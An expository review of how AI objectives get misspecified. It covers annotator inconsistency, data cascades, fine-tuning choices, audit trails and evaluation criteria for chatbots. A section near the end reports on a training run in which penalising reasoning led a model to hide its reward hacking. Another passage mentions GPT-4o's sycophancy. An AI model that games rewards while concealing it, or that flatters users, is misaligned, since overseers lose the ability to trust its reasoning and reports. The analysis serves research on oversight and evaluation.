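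In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of closely matching items that the same person had rated. In 136 of them (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical answers, and people may have had good reason to score the others differently. The researchers then examined 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same.

They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello". They classed 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four were apparent lapses of attention or misunderstandings of the task, and one seemed to be a real but unsettled view. The paper cites the link between generic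 content and non-attitudes as support for its categories, but the researchers had used the type of content to assign those categories. The ratings are therefore evidence that people sometimes score the same thing very differently, but they don't establish the reasons.

In PluriHarms, the same person's ratings of two paired prompts differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs, and 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction they expected. The three pairs with equivalent meanings are a fairer test of consistency. On these, 71% of ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.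 A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings.

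They then simulated panels of five people and compared the panels' majority labels with those from all annotators. Labels flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels came from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The published 18.6% matches the two counts added together, so it overstates the effect of filtering. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably flip some borderline labels too, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

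The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing one half would therefore move the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 that the paper attributes to filtering.

A larger problem is that the prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Suppose there are three prompts about self-harm: one asks for support, one for information about risks and one for a method. One annotator rates them 10, 50 and 90, while another rates all three 90 because the subject is alarming. If their other ratings vary equally, the second annotator counts as more consistent, although the first has read more carefully. The second also has a higher average rating, which could help explain why consistent annotators seemed stricter. Filtering by this measure might therefore remove some of the most discerning annotators along with some careless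 ones. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### The case for a single label

One reason to remove disagreement is that some of it is plainly carelessness, which it would be odd to preserve as a minority view. One PRISM rater gave 91 to an answer that only repeated the user's words. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees described tired annotators making honest mistakes, and others judging the sentiment of a text from keywords instead of reading it.

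People's backgrounds also explain less disagreement than one might expect. In PluriHarms, personal traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse accounted for 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts accounted for 27%. They point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. The remaining variation could come from carelessness or from values that the questionnaires did not measure.

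Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that annotators' traits did not predict it. But attention checks mainly catch people who aren't reading at all, so someone who passes them may still be tired by the 120th prompt.

Having the same person label some items twice would provide better evidence, because someone who repeats an unpopular answer is less likely to have made a careless mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Yet only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported any such check, according to a count cited by Harvey and colleagues. One of their interviewees doubted that anyone had ever done it. Repetition cannot distinguish a different opinion from a different reading of the instructions or a hurried rater's habit of picking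 the more confident-sounding answer, because all three can produce the same answer twice.

The other argument for a single label is practical. Three of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous but still needed one answer for the next stage of the project. A chatbot likewise has to give one reply. But developers can keep the disagreement in the data and decide later how to handle it. If 40% of people find a reply harmful, a general chatbot might still give it, while a tutoring chatbot for children might avoid any reply that more than 10% find harmful. A developer who has only the majority label cannot apply that 10% limit.

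### Matching the remedy to the problem

The table pairs the five sources of trouble that Harvey and colleagues distinguish with some of their remedies, with examples added.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator labels a bus as a car | Retrain the annotator, give feedback or filter their labels |
| Ambiguity | The guidelines do not mention SUVs | Rewrite the guidelines or change the categories |
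| Impossibility | The image is too blurred to identify the vehicle | Process the data again or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | People differ over whether a joke is harmful | Clarify whose judgement the label should express |
| Identity | An AI model answers a survey of human preferences | Remove annotators outside the intended group |

Removing annotators helps with only two of these problems. Harvey and colleagues recommend adding a "cannot be labelled" option, which helps to separate impossible items from ambiguous instructions. They also recommend using repeated items alongside the usual agreement scores.

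More broadly, Harvey and colleagues propose treating annotation as measurement and testing its validity in several ways. Content validity means that the labels cover the whole concept, which the trial-transcript team partly gave up. Convergent validity means that the labels correlate with sound measures of related concepts, and predictive validity means that they help to predict relevant outcomes. Discriminant validity means that they do not track something irrelevant. In widely used tests of language understanding, for instance, researchers could predict which annotator had written some of the examples, so those examples reflected their writers' habits as well as the intended skill. Harvey and colleagues did not test whether teams that follow this advice produce better labels.

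### Keeping all the labels

Developers can also keep every label instead of only the majority label. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model fitted to their individual choices gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the model is fitted to the majority choices of five-person panels instead, A wins about 68% of comparisons and its lead grows to 0.77. Voting makes a mild preference look stronger, and larger panels exaggerate it further. Individual labels preserve the correct average, but an ordinary reward model gives each answer only one score, so it cannot represent who disagreed.

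Personalised models try to predict each person's judgement. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings significantly better when adapted to individual annotators, though still far from perfectly. Each annotator had rated 150 prompts, far more than many projects could collect from one person. A personalised model may learn someone's reactions to particular wordings as well as their values, and better predictions alone would not distinguish the two.

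### Asking annotators to state their standpoint

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to explain how their background affected their judgements, a practice they call reflexive annotating. Thirty crowdworkers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with a relevant part of their identity, and wrote a short explanation. The researchers interviewed five of them afterwards.

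The explanations contained information that a score would have left out. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". A Black woman who was unhappy with her skin wrote that this made her feel good, while a White woman took it to mean that she was not pretty enough for society. Some people also reconsidered, including one who had rated the job advertisement "very fair" but later noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people.

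Other answers were harder to use. One person wrote about people on low incomes but tagged the passage with gender. Another highlighted the word "exclusive" without saying whether it was good or bad, and one explanation was just "Women". Several interviewees found the task emotionally difficult. One recalled painful childhood experiences, another felt guilty about being privileged, and a third worried about who would see the data.

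The study cannot show whether the method improves labels, because the researchers had no comparison group and did not train a model. They also chose texts with obvious fairness problems and asked workers directly how their social identity had shaped their view. Workers may have constructed an explanation because they were asked for one, much as survey respondents produce opinions they did not hold before.

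The task took 32 minutes on average, or £4.80 for two texts at £9 an hour. Longer tasks would spread the cost of the introductory exercises over more texts, but few clients could afford to collect every label this way. Arzberger and colleagues propose using the information selectively. A team could, for instance, reserve such questions for items on which people disagree but each give the same answer when asked again.

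## Preparing data and building the model

Once annotators have finished, engineers decide which records to keep, which existing model to build on, which metric to improve and when to stop. Each decision can change the specified objective, even if every label is correct. For example, a record that engineers delete no longer counts towards that objective.

Suppose engineers remove any photographs that show dust from a set of eye photographs, then train a model on the rest. The model classifies 98% of clean photographs correctly, but only 60% of dusty ones. If the engineers also test it only on clean photographs, they will measure an accuracy of 98%. In a clinic where 30% of photographs are dusty, its accuracy is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 87%. The engineers trained the model as though patients with dusty photographs mattered less, without ever deciding that they did.

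### Data cascades

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) report a similar failure in real models for detecting eye disease. The models had learned from clean images and missed the disease when small specks of dust appeared. The researchers call such failures data cascades, meaning data problems that compound and cause harm later in a project. Between May and July 2020, the researchers, all at Google, held video interviews with 53 people who built AI for uses such as healthcare, farming, credit and conservation. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 the United States, and 14 East or West Africa.

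Forty-nine interviewees (92%) described at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3%) described two or more. The table shows the four kinds of cascade.

| Origin of the cascade | Interviewees reporting it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the physical world | 29 (54.7%) | A traffic camera shifts slightly and the model stops detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 23 (43.4%) | Developers do not realise that their records omit most poaching attacks |
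| Conflicting priorities | 17 (32.1%) | Data collectors leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation | 11 (20.8%) | Collaborators change the data format and a team loses four months of medical robotics data |

The 92% is a share of people, not of projects, although the paper's abstract calls it "prevalence". It therefore includes anyone who had one bad experience in ten projects. The definition of a cascade is also broad, covering everything from wasted effort to harm to patients, and the interviewers asked specifically about data problems. The researchers decided from the transcripts what counted as a cascade and did not calculate how often two of them would agree. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 45.3% had several cascades in a single project. The figures are good evidence that people in this kind of work commonly run into such problems,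 but they do not show what proportion of AI systems have them.

### How missing records misdirected a poaching model

One interviewee in India had built a model to predict where poachers might strike. After the team deployed it, patrollers objected that the predicted locations were wrong. The developers worked with them to find out why, and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data.

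Ordinary testing would not reveal this. Suppose there are 10 attacks near a ranger station and 30 in a distant forest. Rangers record 80% of the attacks near the station but only 10% of those in the forest, so the data contain eight attacks near the station and three in the forest. If developers want to predict attacks but use recorded attacks as the target variable, the model will rank the station area as more dangerous. It will still score well when tested on other records from the same rangers, because those records also omit most of the forest attacks.

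Following the predictions could make matters worse. Rangers who spend more time near the station will record even more of the attacks there, which will strengthen the pattern in the next round of training data. In the real project, patrollers were already short of resources, and the wrong predictions could have drawn them into some areas while poachers moved to others.

Sambasivan and colleagues distinguish how well a model fits its data from how well the data represent the world. Developers had many standard measures of fit, such as accuracy, but none of data quality. Developers working on wildlife projects learned only later that they also needed to know where the water sources were, which land was farmed, and whether a person in the data was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher. Patrollers could probably have told them much of this at the start, but teams typically brought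 in such experts to collect data or explain a failure, rather than to help throughout.

Cascades caused by physical changes took longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment. The researchers conclude that most cascades were avoidable, and some interviewees' experience supports this. One aquaculture team, for example, recorded even the time of a lunch break in its field notes, and that detail later saved a large part of its dataset. But because of the pandemic, the researchers could not watch anyone work and had to rely on people tracing a known failure back to its cause. Teams that took the same risks without a failure would have had no cascade to report.

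### Why data work goes unrewarded

Interviewees knew that data quality mattered, but better models brought them publications, citations and jobs. Improvements to data were hard to track and seldom earned credit. Clients were reluctant to pay for careful data collection and expected impressive results quickly. Some developers artificially raised a model's performance for demonstrations. University courses had mostly used clean, ready-made datasets, so many developers had never learned how to collect data or train the people who label it.

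The usual metrics can even make good data work look harmful. Suppose the eye-photograph team puts the dusty images back and retrains its model, which now classifies 95% of both clean and dusty images correctly. Accuracy falls from 98% to 95% on the old test of clean photographs, but rises from 87% to 95% in the clinic. A manager who looks only at the test score would think the engineer had made the product worse.

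The nurses, patrollers and farmers who collected data often did so on top of their ordinary jobs, without adequate pay. One health worker in India stopped making an effort because the salary was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the data. Doctors working with another team did not want to run tests for long enough, and 25–30% of their recordings were too short to use. Paying for data can also distort it. Some field workers paid per task invented entries, and high payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind.

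Sambasivan and colleagues recommend that employers consider data maintenance in promotions, that conferences require documentation of datasets, and that developers share publications and other rewards with the people who collect the data. They did not test these measures. However, one interviewee reported that data improved when collectors could see its quality as they entered it, which suggests that feedback may help even if pay stays the same.

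### Adapting a pre-trained model

Engineers also inherit decisions from other people's models. Most teams now start with a pre-trained vision model, which another group has trained on a large general collection of images, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) followed this work in several computer vision laboratories, along with the construction of a test dataset.

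At one meeting, Engdahl watched a biologist, called John in the study, ask computer scientists for help with tracking seabirds. John wanted to know how long the birds left their chicks unattended while fishing. He had started with YOLO, a widely used model for finding objects in images. Its training images did not include his species, so outside scientists at a hackathon helped him label eggs, chicks and adults. Other software read the numbers on the birds' foot rings. But when the birds huddled together, as they did when another species attacked, the identity labels switched from one bird to another.

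A model can detect every bird correctly and still confuse one with another. Suppose one bird is away from 10:00 to 10:30 and another from 10:10 to 11:00, so their trips last 30 and 50 minutes. If the system confuses them when they return, it will record trips of 60 and 20 minutes. The average is still 40 minutes, but the figures for the individual birds are wrong. John also planned to track breeding pairs, for which such errors would matter more. A standard score for detecting birds would be the same whether the model was used to average trip lengths or to track pairs.

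The computer scientists suggested several technical fixes, none of which seemed to suit the problem. Then John mentioned that his infrared camera showed the birds' feet heating up when they returned from fishing. Somebody realised that hot feet could distinguish a newly arrived bird from the others. The group agreed to equip one station with heat detection and use its data to train a model for the other cameras, although John warned that sunny days might affect the results. The temperature readings became central to John's tracking system, but Engdahl does not report how many identity errors remained. The episode shows the advantage of having somebody who knows the subject present while engineers are still changing the model, whereas the poaching team consulted its patrollers only after deployment.

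Engdahl learned through an interview about another project, in which a laboratory in the United States wanted to estimate carbon emissions by using dashboard cameras to identify the make, model and speed of passing cars. The team fine-tuned YOLO, expanded a set of 152 car categories to 4,900, and compressed part of the system to run on a small device. The team also ignored vehicles more than 15 metres away, a limit Engdahl describes as relatively arbitrary. On a wide road, that limit could exclude the far lanes. If lorries mostly used those lanes, the estimate would be too low, however well the model recognised nearby cars. The team struggled to persuade people to install the equipment, and the model ultimately could not run on the dashcam hardware.

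A pre-trained model can also supply the labels for training another model. During a month at a North American laboratory, Engdahl studied a system for predicting dancers' movements. The researchers collected online videos of couples dancing and used software to estimate each dancer's position in three dimensions. They then trained a model on these estimates, which one of them called a "pseudo ground truth". If the software regularly misplaces an arm hidden behind a partner, the new model will learn to misplace it too, and a test against the same estimates would score the error as correct.

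### Deciding that a model works

A team has to decide which score matters before deciding whether the score is high enough. Suppose a company wants to predict which of its 1,000 customers will leave, and 50 of them will. A model that predicts that nobody will leave is 95% accurate. Another model flags 100 customers, 40 of whom leave. It misses 10 and wrongly flags 60, so it is 93% accurate. A team that compares accuracy alone would choose the first model, even though it identifies none of the customers who will leave.

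*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes two projects, one on predicting customer departures and one on special financing. Both come from the same fieldwork as the credit-score case, in a data science team of eight to eleven people that served many subsidiaries. The paper identifies four recurring sources of doubt: whether numbers settle a question, whether results fit what people in the business already believe, whether the data are credible, and whether anyone can understand the model.

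Teams dealt with these doubts partly by having data scientists reproduce results, mostly by technical means, a practice Passi and Jackson call algorithmic witnessing. They also used deliberative accountability, in which people with different expertise negotiate whether a system is good enough. Teams considered a model to be working when they trusted it enough to act on it, and they rarely decided this by applying fixed criteria.

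Reproducing a result can uncover a programming error, but if the reproduction uses the same target as the original, it will share any flaw in that target. Discussion with other departments is more likely to reveal such a flaw. For example, a sales manager who sees customers leave every month would immediately reject a model that predicts nobody will leave.

Business intuition can be wrong. Suppose a manager believes that customers leave because of price rises, but slow repairs matter more in the model. The manager may think the model is broken. If the data scientists then add and remove inputs until price matters most, they build the manager's belief into the model, which will seem to confirm it. Passi and Jackson explain how people come to trust a model, but that trust is not evidence that the model serves its purpose. A team could guard against this by writing down what it expects, and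 what would change its mind, before it sees the results.

Professional reputation also affects these judgements. Engdahl found that vision researchers called a makeshift solution a "trick" if they were neutral about it and a "hack" if they wanted to criticise it. In one discussion, researchers were choosing between a familiar way of representing motion and a more flexible one. The familiar method risked looking like a hack, while choosing the flexible one could signal foresight, although its performance was less certain. Researchers who choose partly on these grounds are optimising for their colleagues' admiration as well as for what the system should do.

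Passing technical tests may not be enough either. The chief executive of a medical technology company told Engdahl about a system that marked organs and tumours on scans to help doctors plan radiotherapy. It passed its evaluations, but hospitals could not send patients' data to the company's cloud service, even encrypted. The company installed powerful servers in the hospitals instead, then found that restrictions on internet access in some Asian markets prevented it from updating them remotely. If it had discovered a fault in the model, those hospitals would have kept using the faulty version. The company eventually sent updates on external disks.

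### Ethnographic audit trails

Software teams already keep detailed records of changes to their code, but these often omit the reasons for the changes. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, proposes that a social scientist or ethicist work inside an AI laboratory and keep an "ethnographic audit trail", a chronological record of decisions, the alternatives people considered, who influenced the choices and the reasons for them. An auditor could use it alongside the code and the model's test results.

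The proposal comes from Wu's study of a non-profit foundation's AI laboratory in Belgrade between October and December 2023. The laboratory was building a system to transcribe and summarise international conferences. To define a summary, its staff consulted a linguist, who divided conversations into questions and answers, and a debater, who divided the answers into key points and supporting facts. The staff instructed the system to extract those points and facts. But the foundation's lead reporter, who had covered the same conference for years, most wanted to know what new things speakers had said. A summary could list every key point correctly without showing her which were new. The laboratory later began research on comparing each year's discussions with earlier ones.

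The table shows what such a record might add to a code log, using Wu's case and two of Engdahl's.

| Decision | What a code log might contain | What fieldwork added |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise speeches as points and facts | New instructions for the summarising model | The format came from a linguist and a debater, while the lead reporter wanted novelty |
| Ignore distant cars | A limit of 15 metres | The limit was relatively arbitrary |
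| Make an animated body move in an S shape | A hand-written movement | A colleague wondered whether the model had learned it, and its author had not checked whether it was in the training data |

When Wu published the proposal, nobody had tested it in AI development. The Belgrade study shows that an observer can learn about decisions that a code log would omit, but Wu did not compare auditors who had an ethnographic trail with auditors who did not. Wu also helped to build the system as a paid intern, drawing flowcharts of panel discussions and using them to write instructions for the summariser. Wu says the research was academically independent, and acknowledges influencing what counted as a good summary. An observer who takes part in the work may understand it better, but should record their influence on it.

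Wu notes that an observer cannot record the background to every changed line of code, and must know enough about programming to recognise which changes matter. Laboratories may also refuse to admit observers. Wu found that people with more programming skill gained more trust and saw more of the technical work. Because the method is expensive and hard to scale, Wu recommends it mainly for new, fast-moving or high-stakes uses, such as healthcare and legal systems.

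### A penalty applied to the wrong text

Outsiders know about one recent case only because Google disclosed it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without properly doing the task, as when a coding model writes a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

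Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses an existing small run that was not part of any production model. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, so someone monitoring only the model's language would have thought that the problem was shrinking. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

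In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the model's mentions of its shortcuts, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused more shortcuts, since the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote.

Suppose, for example, that an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.6, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty is 0.5. If the penalty applies to every shortcut, a shortcut earns only 0.5, less than the average honest attempt. If it applies only when the reasoning mentions the shortcut, an unmentioned shortcut still earns 1, so training favours shortcuts that the model does not mention.

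Such a slip differs from a badly chosen goal. Let U be what the developers want, V the objective they chose, and W the objective their code applies. If b, v and w are the options that score highest under U, V and W respectively, the total cost is

U(b) − U(w) = [U(b) − U(v)] + [U(v) − U(w)].

Misspecification includes both the loss from choosing the wrong objective (the first bracket) and the loss from implementing the chosen objective wrongly (the second). The problem with the hospital algorithm that predicted medical costs belongs in the first bracket. Its code did what the manufacturer intended, so checking the code would not have helped. Google's accident belongs in the second, and engineers could correct it without changing their minds about what to penalise.

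The same reward could also result from a bad choice. Another team might deliberately penalise any mention of shortcuts, hoping to discourage their use, and its code and results could look exactly like Google's. Somebody would need to know what the team meant to do to tell the two cases apart.

An observer on site could have recorded that intention before anyone knew the outcome. They might also have learned who connected the penalty to the reasoning, whether anyone questioned it, how long it went unnoticed and what led Google to examine the run. They could have asked whether engineers then checked other runs for the same fault. But they might easily have missed the slip, especially if it was a small code change. They would also have needed Google's measurements to discover that unmentioned shortcuts had increased.

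Google was admitting a mistake, but the mistake also supports its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. That gave the company a reason to publish this mistake that it would not have for others. An independent record of the laboratory's work could show how many other mistakes its engineers found, including any that taught no useful lesson.

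## Setting evaluation criteria for language-model products

A question can have many good answers, so a team building a chatbot rarely has an answer key. Instead, the team writes criteria, such as "the answer gives a reason for its advice", and decides who will apply them. Subject experts are the natural choice, but their time is expensive, so developers often rate answers themselves or give the criteria to a second language model, called an LLM judge.

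*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team made these decisions. Szymanski spent 12 weeks as a member of the team.

### A chatbot for university teachers

The team consisted of a project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer at a private American university. They were building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise the university's teachers on classroom problems, as consultants at its teaching centre already did. Between June and August 2025, Szymanski observed the work for 70.8 hours, read the team's Slack messages and emails, and interviewed the developers and the experts who helped them.

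The developers wanted recordings of real consultations to train the chatbot and as a standard for judging its answers. Consultations took place every day, but recording them would have required consent, and might have discouraged teachers from coming or changed what they said. The project manager decided not to press for recordings, since the centre would have had extra work and no direct benefit. The team staged some consultations instead, but could recruit only four participants. The transcripts were full of fillers and short replies that took a lot of work to clean up. People also talk to a consultant differently from how they type to a chatbot.

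Next, the developers built a chatbot that simulated a teacher with a problem. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, typed advice to it at their own pace and produced more than 130 dialogues. These resembled the final product more closely than the transcripts did, but the questions now came from a language model. The team checked the questions with an LLM judge, using criteria that a team member had written, and the ratings ranged from good to excellent. One expert found the questions so repetitive that they could manage only two or three conversations at a time, and looked for unusual ones to stay interested. Another pointed out that real clients are sometimes vulnerable when they seek help, and need advice that won't endanger their careers. The team had no real consultations for comparison, so they could not use the judge to tell how often the simulated teachers should have raised such worries.

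The team then decided that 130 dialogues were too few for fine-tuning, so it generated synthetic ones modelled on the experts' dialogues, bringing the dataset to 1,000. The team did not have time to check the synthetic dialogues directly, so they added no new expert judgement to the dataset. It reviewed only what the chatbot wrote after training on them.

Using synthetic dialogues was riskier than moving from speech to typing. The move to typing gave up some realism, but it suited a product that people would type to. The synthetic dialogues did not bring the test closer to the product in this way. The team chose them because they were quick to produce, and did not find out what using them had changed.

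### How the experts' ratings were replaced

The developers drafted their first criteria from online guides to good teaching advice but found them too generic. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who edited the draft and compared the chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's scores. The experts often disagreed with the judge. They made only minor edits, rewording criteria, adjusting the scales and adding context, because they could not rerun the judge to see whether the scores improved. Some also found it hard to remember that they were evaluating the criteria, and kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot.

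The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, planning to compare their ratings with the judge's. The experts had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and justify each rating. They found this too tedious, so the developers took over the rating. After the workshops, the developers believed they had a reasonable sense of how an expert would apply the criteria. They could have tested this by having an expert rate a few dozen of the same answers and comparing the ratings, but Szymanski and colleagues do not describe such a test.

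The LLM judge did the routine scoring, and the developers tried different prompts until its rankings came closer to those of the experts and developers. This is a sensible way to improve a judge, but it makes the final agreement look better than it is. Suppose a team has expert verdicts on 30 pairs of answers and tries 20 prompts, each of which would agree with the experts 70% of the time in the long run. If the prompts make independent errors, the best of them will match about 85% of the 30 verdicts on average, with the excess over 70% due to luck. To measure real agreement, the team would need verdicts that it had not used to choose the prompt. The study reports no figure for either apparent or real agreement. The technical lead noticed that adding something to the prompt could change the scores.

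The developers used the scores to compare their chatbot with a standard GPT model. If nearly all the scores on a criterion were perfect, they took this as a sign that the criterion might not matter and tried another. A criterion that both models always meet can't help developers choose between them, but it may still be essential. For example, if both models always protect a client's confidentiality and the team stops checking, the team won't notice when a later version fails in 5% of conversations. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a meeting of academics and technology companies, recommends giving each metric a clear role in decisions. The confidentiality check could then remain as a guardrail that can block a release but isn't used to rank models.

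The study followed one team at one university and ended before the chatbot went into long-term use, so nobody knows whether the substitutions made its advice worse. Szymanski had previously studied how to evaluate language models and sometimes contributed to meetings, which may have made the team more reflective than most.

### Evaluation in commercial products

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners about how their teams evaluate their products for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). The interviews took place between February and May 2025. The practitioners' employers ranged from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, and most built products on existing models instead of training their own. The table lists the ten evaluation activities the practitioners described.

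| Activity | Interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting users' feedback | 17 | Watching people use the product while they think aloud |
| Working with experts | 15 | Lawyers check legal answers |
| Turning impressions into criteria | 14 | "Useful" becomes "saves money or improves quality" |
| Choosing metrics | 14 | One accuracy score that managers can follow |
| Running automated tests | 13 | A model checks whether answers match their source documents |
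| Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 | Designers and engineers compare their definitions |
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 | A designer tries prompts and notes what feels wrong |
| Making tests reusable | 11 | A table links each test to a product requirement |
| Arguing for evaluation | 10 | A team makes the case for funding user studies |
| Documenting methods | 6 | Cards define each metric for other teams |

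Most of this depends on people's judgement, and only three interviewees were actively using LLM judges. A larger study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), similarly found that 74% of teams that had deployed AI agents relied mainly on human evaluation.

Vibe checks can catch problems that no metric covers, though they sound unscientific and some interviewees were embarrassed by them. In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that turned out to be sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the automated evaluations had generally looked good and that users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that it felt "slightly off", but no evaluation tracked sycophancy. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.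 The case doesn't show how often testers have similar feelings about models that turn out to be fine.

Earlier research had shown teams using every metric they could find. Van der Maden and colleagues found that their interviewees tended to use fewer, and preferred metrics they could act on or explain. One data scientist chose measures "that I can actively do something to improve". At another company, designers, product managers and engineers discovered that they had been talking about different things. They settled on groundedness, or whether the customer's documents support an answer, because it was the option people rejected least.

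Developers need metrics they can act on, but how easily they can act on a metric is a poor guide to how much it matters. For example, an answer can be fully grounded in the customer's documents and still be wrong because those documents are out of date. The team could then work hard on groundedness while users continued to receive bad advice.

Even with such metrics, 17 of the 19 struggled to turn results into improvements, which is the gap the paper's title refers to. Some results were too vague to act on. When a young Black woman told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising, the developers believed her but could not tell whether to change its tone, its persona or the length of its answers. Other results were precise but had too many possible causes. A low score might come from the prompt, the model, the document search or some combination. Even six adjustable parts with two settings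 each make 64 versions to compare. The interviewee whose company had chosen groundedness asked what they would do about a score of 0.5 and whether they would ever withdraw the product, but got no answer.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that teams decide in advance what each likely failure would look like and what they could adjust, keep notes on what worked, and change one part at a time. These suggestions come partly from teams that seemed to cope well, but the researchers did not test them. Changing one part at a time can miss faults that require two changes at once. For example, retrieving more documents may help only if the team also changes the prompt to instruct the model to use them.

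### Criteria that change during grading

Teams cannot write all their criteria in advance, because some become apparent only when people read real outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine practitioners to evaluate a model that had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. The practitioners gave outputs a thumbs up or down, while a tool called EvalGen generated automatic checks and selected those that best matched their grades.

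The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but had to start grading before they could discover what their criteria were. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of these five had required every item in the model's list to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require this of only most items. One of the two also gave some outputs bad grades just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the outputs were bad.

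Grading also showed that participants meant different things by the same written criterion. All of them wanted outputs without hashtags, but one wanted a tweet containing "#Nike" to produce no entry for Nike, while another wanted the entry without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check that looked for the symbol, which suited only the second participant.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, much as courts refine the law as new cases arrive. They may be right, but their participants had at most 40 minutes, and most worked on a task that was not their own. People who know what a product is for might settle on criteria sooner.

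*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared the criteria people wrote before and after seeing a model's outputs. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs wrote criteria for three prompts, read three answers to each, and then revised their criteria. Five language models did the same. The dietitians began with nutritional standards and wrote nothing about whether an answer was easy to understand. After reading the answers, they added or revised an average of 4.2 criteria about ease of understanding. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 before reading to 0.6 afterwards, but the second count excludes unchanged criteria, so the dietitians may have kept the earlier ones.

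Some additions corrected the models' answers, as when one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Other additions copied features of the answers, such as a bulleted list of foods. The language models mostly wrote criteria that described what the answers already contained. In one case, a teacher wanted a hint that covered only the first step so that the student could try it, but a model added a criterion that rewarded explaining the next steps too. The researchers therefore ask whether criteria drift is partly overfitting, in which people fit their standards to the particular answers they see. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and review the criteria afterwards, but they did not test whether this produces better scores.

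*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) adds that collecting criteria from examples is not enough for a numerical scale. The criteria must also distinguish a 3 from a 4 and combine into rules that cover every answer. Otherwise, a team can know a lot about what makes answers bad and still score them inconsistently.

### Learning about the goal or lowering the standard

A revised criterion may reflect what people need more accurately, or it may only match what the model already does. Suppose that 60 of 100 outputs contain only proper nouns and another 30 contain mostly proper nouns. Changing the criterion from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" raises the pass rate from 60% to 90%, even though the product is the same. The looser criterion may be right if a person will check the lists before using them. If the lists go straight into a database, the 30 additional passes are errors that the team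 no longer counts.

The team should show an expert the 30 outputs on which the two versions disagree, without revealing which version is newer. If the expert prefers the new verdicts, the team has probably learned something. It should then repeat the comparison on new outputs, because it fitted the revised wording to the old ones. The InstructAI workshops lacked this step, though one expert asked for it, suggesting that they change the wording live and watch how the judge's scores changed.

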